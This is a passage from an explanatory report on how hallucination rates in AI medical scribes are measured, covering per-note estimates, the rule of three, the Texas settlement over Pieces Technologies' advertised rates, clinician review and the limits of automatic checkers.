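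Even with the same definitions, a different task can produce different errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, uses the four types of hallucination from the Tortus study. Of its 19 hallucinations, 12 were contextual errors and none were negations, whereas negations made up 29% of the hallucinations in the Tortus notes. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if negations were equally common in both settings, the probability of finding none in a sample of 19 would be less than 0.2%.

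Because of such differences, Basu and Huynh and Heydari and Alavi both decided against pooling the results of the studies they reviewed.

### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so a rate per note is more useful than a rate per sentence. The 450 notes in the Tortus study had 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each, and 191 hallucinations, or 0.42 per note. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being false, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be:

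1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

Major hallucinations occurred in 84 of 12,999 sentences, or 0.65%, and the same formula gives a major hallucination in 17% of notes, or about one in six. Hallucinations of any severity occurred in one sentence in 68, which works out to about one note in three.

However, hallucinations are probably not independent. A model that mistakes a brother's warfarin for the patient's may list the drug, invent a reason for it and add blood tests to the plan. Such clusters reduce the share of notes affected. If every affected note had three hallucinated sentences, the 191 would affect about 64 notes, or 14%. The share can't exceed 42%, which would require each hallucinated sentence to be in a different note.

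The setups also differed. The fact-extraction experiment produced 54 hallucinations in only 25 notes. If we apply the formula separately to that experiment and to the others, the estimate falls from 35% to 31%.

None of these figures is the error rate of a product. The study used one 2023 version of GPT-4 and deliberately varied the instructions. Seventeen of the 18 experiments used consultations from PriMock, which has only 57, so the same conversations appear many times. One experiment began with a deliberately bad note to test whether a second pass by the model could repair it. In another, clinicians wrote the notes, so the 1.47% figure for "LLM" hallucinations includes some written by people.

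### The rule of three and the Pieces settlement

Very low error rates are hard to establish because a small sample may contain no errors. Suppose reviewers check n notes and find none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

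| Notes checked without finding an error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 25 | 12%, or about 1 in 8 |
| 356 | 0.84%, or about 1 in 119 |
| 7,545 | 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The first row applies to one of the best Tortus prompts, which produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but the true rate could still be about one note in eight. Asgari and colleagues use a safety scale on which a "very low" likelihood means below 1%, and 25 notes are too few to show that an error is that rare.

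The next two rows come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a two-month pilot in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for safety. Even if all 356 had been free of errors, the physicians could not have ruled out an error rate of one in 120 notes.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, advertised much lower rates. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company said its rate of "critical" hallucinations was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones was below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software.

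Texas investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. It announced a settlement in September 2024 (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

If the rate was measured per summary, the company would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries without a single severe hallucination. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. Finding one severe hallucination would raise the number needed to about 474,000. The reviewers would also have to catch nearly every severe hallucination. If they noticed only half, finding none in 300,000 summaries would show only that the rate was below 2 in 100,000.

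Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. If the claimed rate was per summary, it would allow up to 54 severe hallucinations among them. If it was per sentence, and the summaries averaged 29 sentences, it would allow more than 1,500, and the company would have needed to check only about 10,000 summaries to support the claim. A hospital can't tell which rate Pieces is claiming without knowing the unit.

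According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement required Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics meant or have a third party substantiate them. It imposed no financial penalty.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". It also told Fierce Healthcare that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and that the industry had no way to classify hallucinations by risk, so Pieces had been developing one. The rule of three shows how much evidence the claim needed, but it doesn't show that Pieces lacked it.

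Hospitals have little outside help in judging such claims. Raj Ratwani, a researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay in May 2026 that there was no federal safeguard to vet scribe software.

### Instability

Testing a tool on sample cases is useful only if its performance on them predicts its performance on similar cases. Granstedt and colleagues call a model unstable when a small change in its input causes a large change in its output.

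The two-pixel scanner shows how this can happen in imaging. If the scanner records only 1% of the true difference between the pixels, the software has to multiply that reading by 100. Noise of 0.1 in the reading would then become a difference of 10. Healthy tissue with values of 5 and 5 would appear as 10 and 0, which looks like a lesion brighter than the real one (9 and 1).

Granstedt and colleagues write that AI models become less stable as measurement quality falls, so a faster or lower-dose scan carries more risk. Developers can make a model more stable by adding noise to its training images, but the model then performs less well.

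Instability is harder to define for text. "I take warfarin" and "I never take warfarin" differ by one word, but a scribe should write very different notes about them. A fair test would change the wording without changing the meaning, for example from "I never take warfarin" to "I'm not on warfarin", and measure how often the drug list changes. The tester would have to run each version several times, because an LLM can also give different answers to identical input. Semantic entropy measures only the variation between answers to identical input.

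A tool with a low average error rate can still be unstable. An AI scribe could get 99 of 100 phrasings right and fail every time on the one that a particular patient uses.

### Which cases are riskier

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of 141 GPs who used AI scribes said consultations with several patients or carers in the room led to more errors, and 35% said the same about patients with complex histories. Both patterns are plausible. More speakers, for example, give the software more chances to mix them up. But the percentages measure how many GPs reported each pattern, not how much the risk increases.

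Interpreters add another risk. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated encounters with 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. The direction of the translation made a large difference:

| Whose speech the interpreter got wrong | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
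| The clinician's | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Perhaps the scribes made fewer errors with the clinician's speech because they could also use the clinician's original words. The clinician may have heard only the interpreter's version of what the patient said, and so had no reason to correct the note. Twenty errors are too few to compare the products, but the difference in errors between patients' and clinicians' speech is large enough to take seriously.

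Image tools seem to hallucinate more when they lack the patient's clinical details. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, models hallucinated in 67.4% of readings with these details and 81.4% without them. (The paper also gives the second figure as 83.5%, but its counts, 1,026 of 1,260, give 81.4%.) The models may not have read the scans any better with the details. The mirage experiments showed that models can describe likely findings without an image, and clinical details make such guesses more accurate.

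Even a genuine risk factor may be a poor way to decide which notes to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carer is present in 200 of 1,000 consultations, and that 20% of the notes from those consultations contain an error, compared with 10% of the rest. That makes 40 faulty notes from consultations with a carer and 80 from the others. A clinic that checked only the notes from consultations with a carer would miss two thirds of the faulty ones.

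It is also hard to predict which design changes will lower the risk. Basu and Huynh report that "Chain-of-Medical-Thought", which gives the model templates for clinical reasoning and adds steps to verify its answer, reduced hallucinations by 38%. Kim and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompts helped. But when the Tortus researchers used a chain-of-thought prompt to extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25.

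This may be because reasoning steps can add to the information in the prompt, whereas short facts extracted from a transcript can lose their context. No experiment has distinguished this explanation from others, such as the choice of task or model. A vendor's statement that its scribe "reasons step by step" is therefore weak evidence about the scribe's error rate.

### What clinicians notice

Vendors and hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 framework for training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that this works only if clinicians are good at finding errors and actually review the output. It argues that published evidence addresses neither condition, because studies of scribes mostly measure time and workload.

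A clinician catches an error only by reviewing the draft carefully and noticing the error, so the share of errors caught is the product of the two rates. In an invented example, clinicians carefully review 80% of drafts and find 70% of the errors in them. They catch 56% of all errors, and the other 44% enter the record. Better training would raise the 70% detection rate but would not help with errors in drafts that nobody reviews carefully.

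Some results on human review are encouraging. According to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. Basu and Huynh similarly give a range of 85–95% for systems with human oversight.

These figures may not carry over to notes written by an LLM. A speech-recognition error often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so a reader can notice it without remembering the consultation. An LLM tends to write a sensible sentence around the same error. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

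Older studies of automated advice are less encouraging. Schwartz and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. In one study they cite, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from an electrocardiogram in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. In another, radiologists misclassified mammograms when a purported AI program suggested the wrong answer.

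The most direct way to test whether clinicians notice AI errors is to give them wrong suggestions on purpose, so that the researchers know how many errors there were to find. But a mammogram experiment is only indirect evidence about AI scribes, because a radiologist can check the suggestion against the image, while a doctor reviewing a note often has only a memory of the conversation.

Good drafts may make errors harder to notice. In a study described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, GPT-4 drafted replies to patients. Physicians could have sent 58% of them without editing, but 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited. A doctor who has approved several good replies in a row may well read the next one less carefully. Granstedt and colleagues expect AI errors to fool health professionals, as they have fooled lawyers.

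Time is another constraint. In simulations summarized by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which would be 90 minutes for 20 patients. Paul Boyer, the Kaiser Permanente psychotherapist, told HealthDay that he worries managers will schedule more patients in the time that scribes are supposed to save. That would leave less time for review. Kaiser Permanente says it doesn't require its clinicians to use AI.

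### Counting the errors that nobody noticed

Routine monitoring can't show how many errors clinicians miss. In the KFF Health News article carried by HealthDay, Abridge said it tracks clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. Clinicians don't edit errors they overlook, so fewer edits could mean that the notes have improved or that clinicians have become less careful. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* has the same limitation, because clinicians audited their own notes. It says independent validation is difficult when vendors keep their models secret.

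Self-reports vary widely too. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of GPs said they correct nearly all of their AI-generated documentation, while 16% correct 10% or less. The second group might have better software, simpler consultations or lower standards. Of the users, 52% considered the errors they found insignificant or minor, but this figure excludes any errors they missed.

A hospital could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by having two people review the same notes separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. The true total would then be about 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4.

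This estimate is probably too low for hallucinations. It assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, but a very plausible error is likely to fool both. Planting known errors in test drafts avoids this problem, provided the planted errors are as plausible as real ones.

### Automatic checkers

Software can check every sentence of a draft without fatigue. Most checkers compare the draft with its source, often by asking an LLM whether the source supports each statement. They can miss a hallucination or flag a correct statement, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error occurs.

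The checker that Bodanki and colleagues built for Epic's hospital summaries agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on nine. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how many hallucinations it missed. The checker later flagged about 12% of facts as hallucinations. If the same share of the 295 facts were hallucinations, there were about 35 hallucinations and 260 correct facts, and a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physicians on 88%. If all nine disagreements were misses, the checker missed 26% of the hallucinations. If all nine were false alarms, it missed none and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the correct facts.

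The value of a warning also depends on how common hallucinations are. The table shows the results for a hypothetical checker that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 3% of correct statements. The top two rates come from the Epic summaries and the Tortus notes.

| Hallucination rate | Caught, per 10,000 statements | Missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
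| 11.79% | 1,061 | 118 | 265 | 80% |
| 1.47% | 132 | 15 | 296 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 300 | 3% |

The same checker seems reliable in the first row and almost useless in the last. At the Tortus rate, it would raise nearly one false alarm per 29-sentence note. As scribes improve, a larger share of its warnings will be wrong, and clinicians may start to ignore the few that are right. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the checker less sensitive, but it will then miss more hallucinations.

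The results of LLM checkers also change with their instructions, as the SOAP-note study and the audit of three commercial scribes showed. A checker may make the same mistake as the model it is checking, as when GPT-4 approved GPT-3.5's dangerous meningitis plan.

Finally, a checker can only compare a note with the source it receives, so it cannot detect that an interpreter left out a patient's hearing problem.
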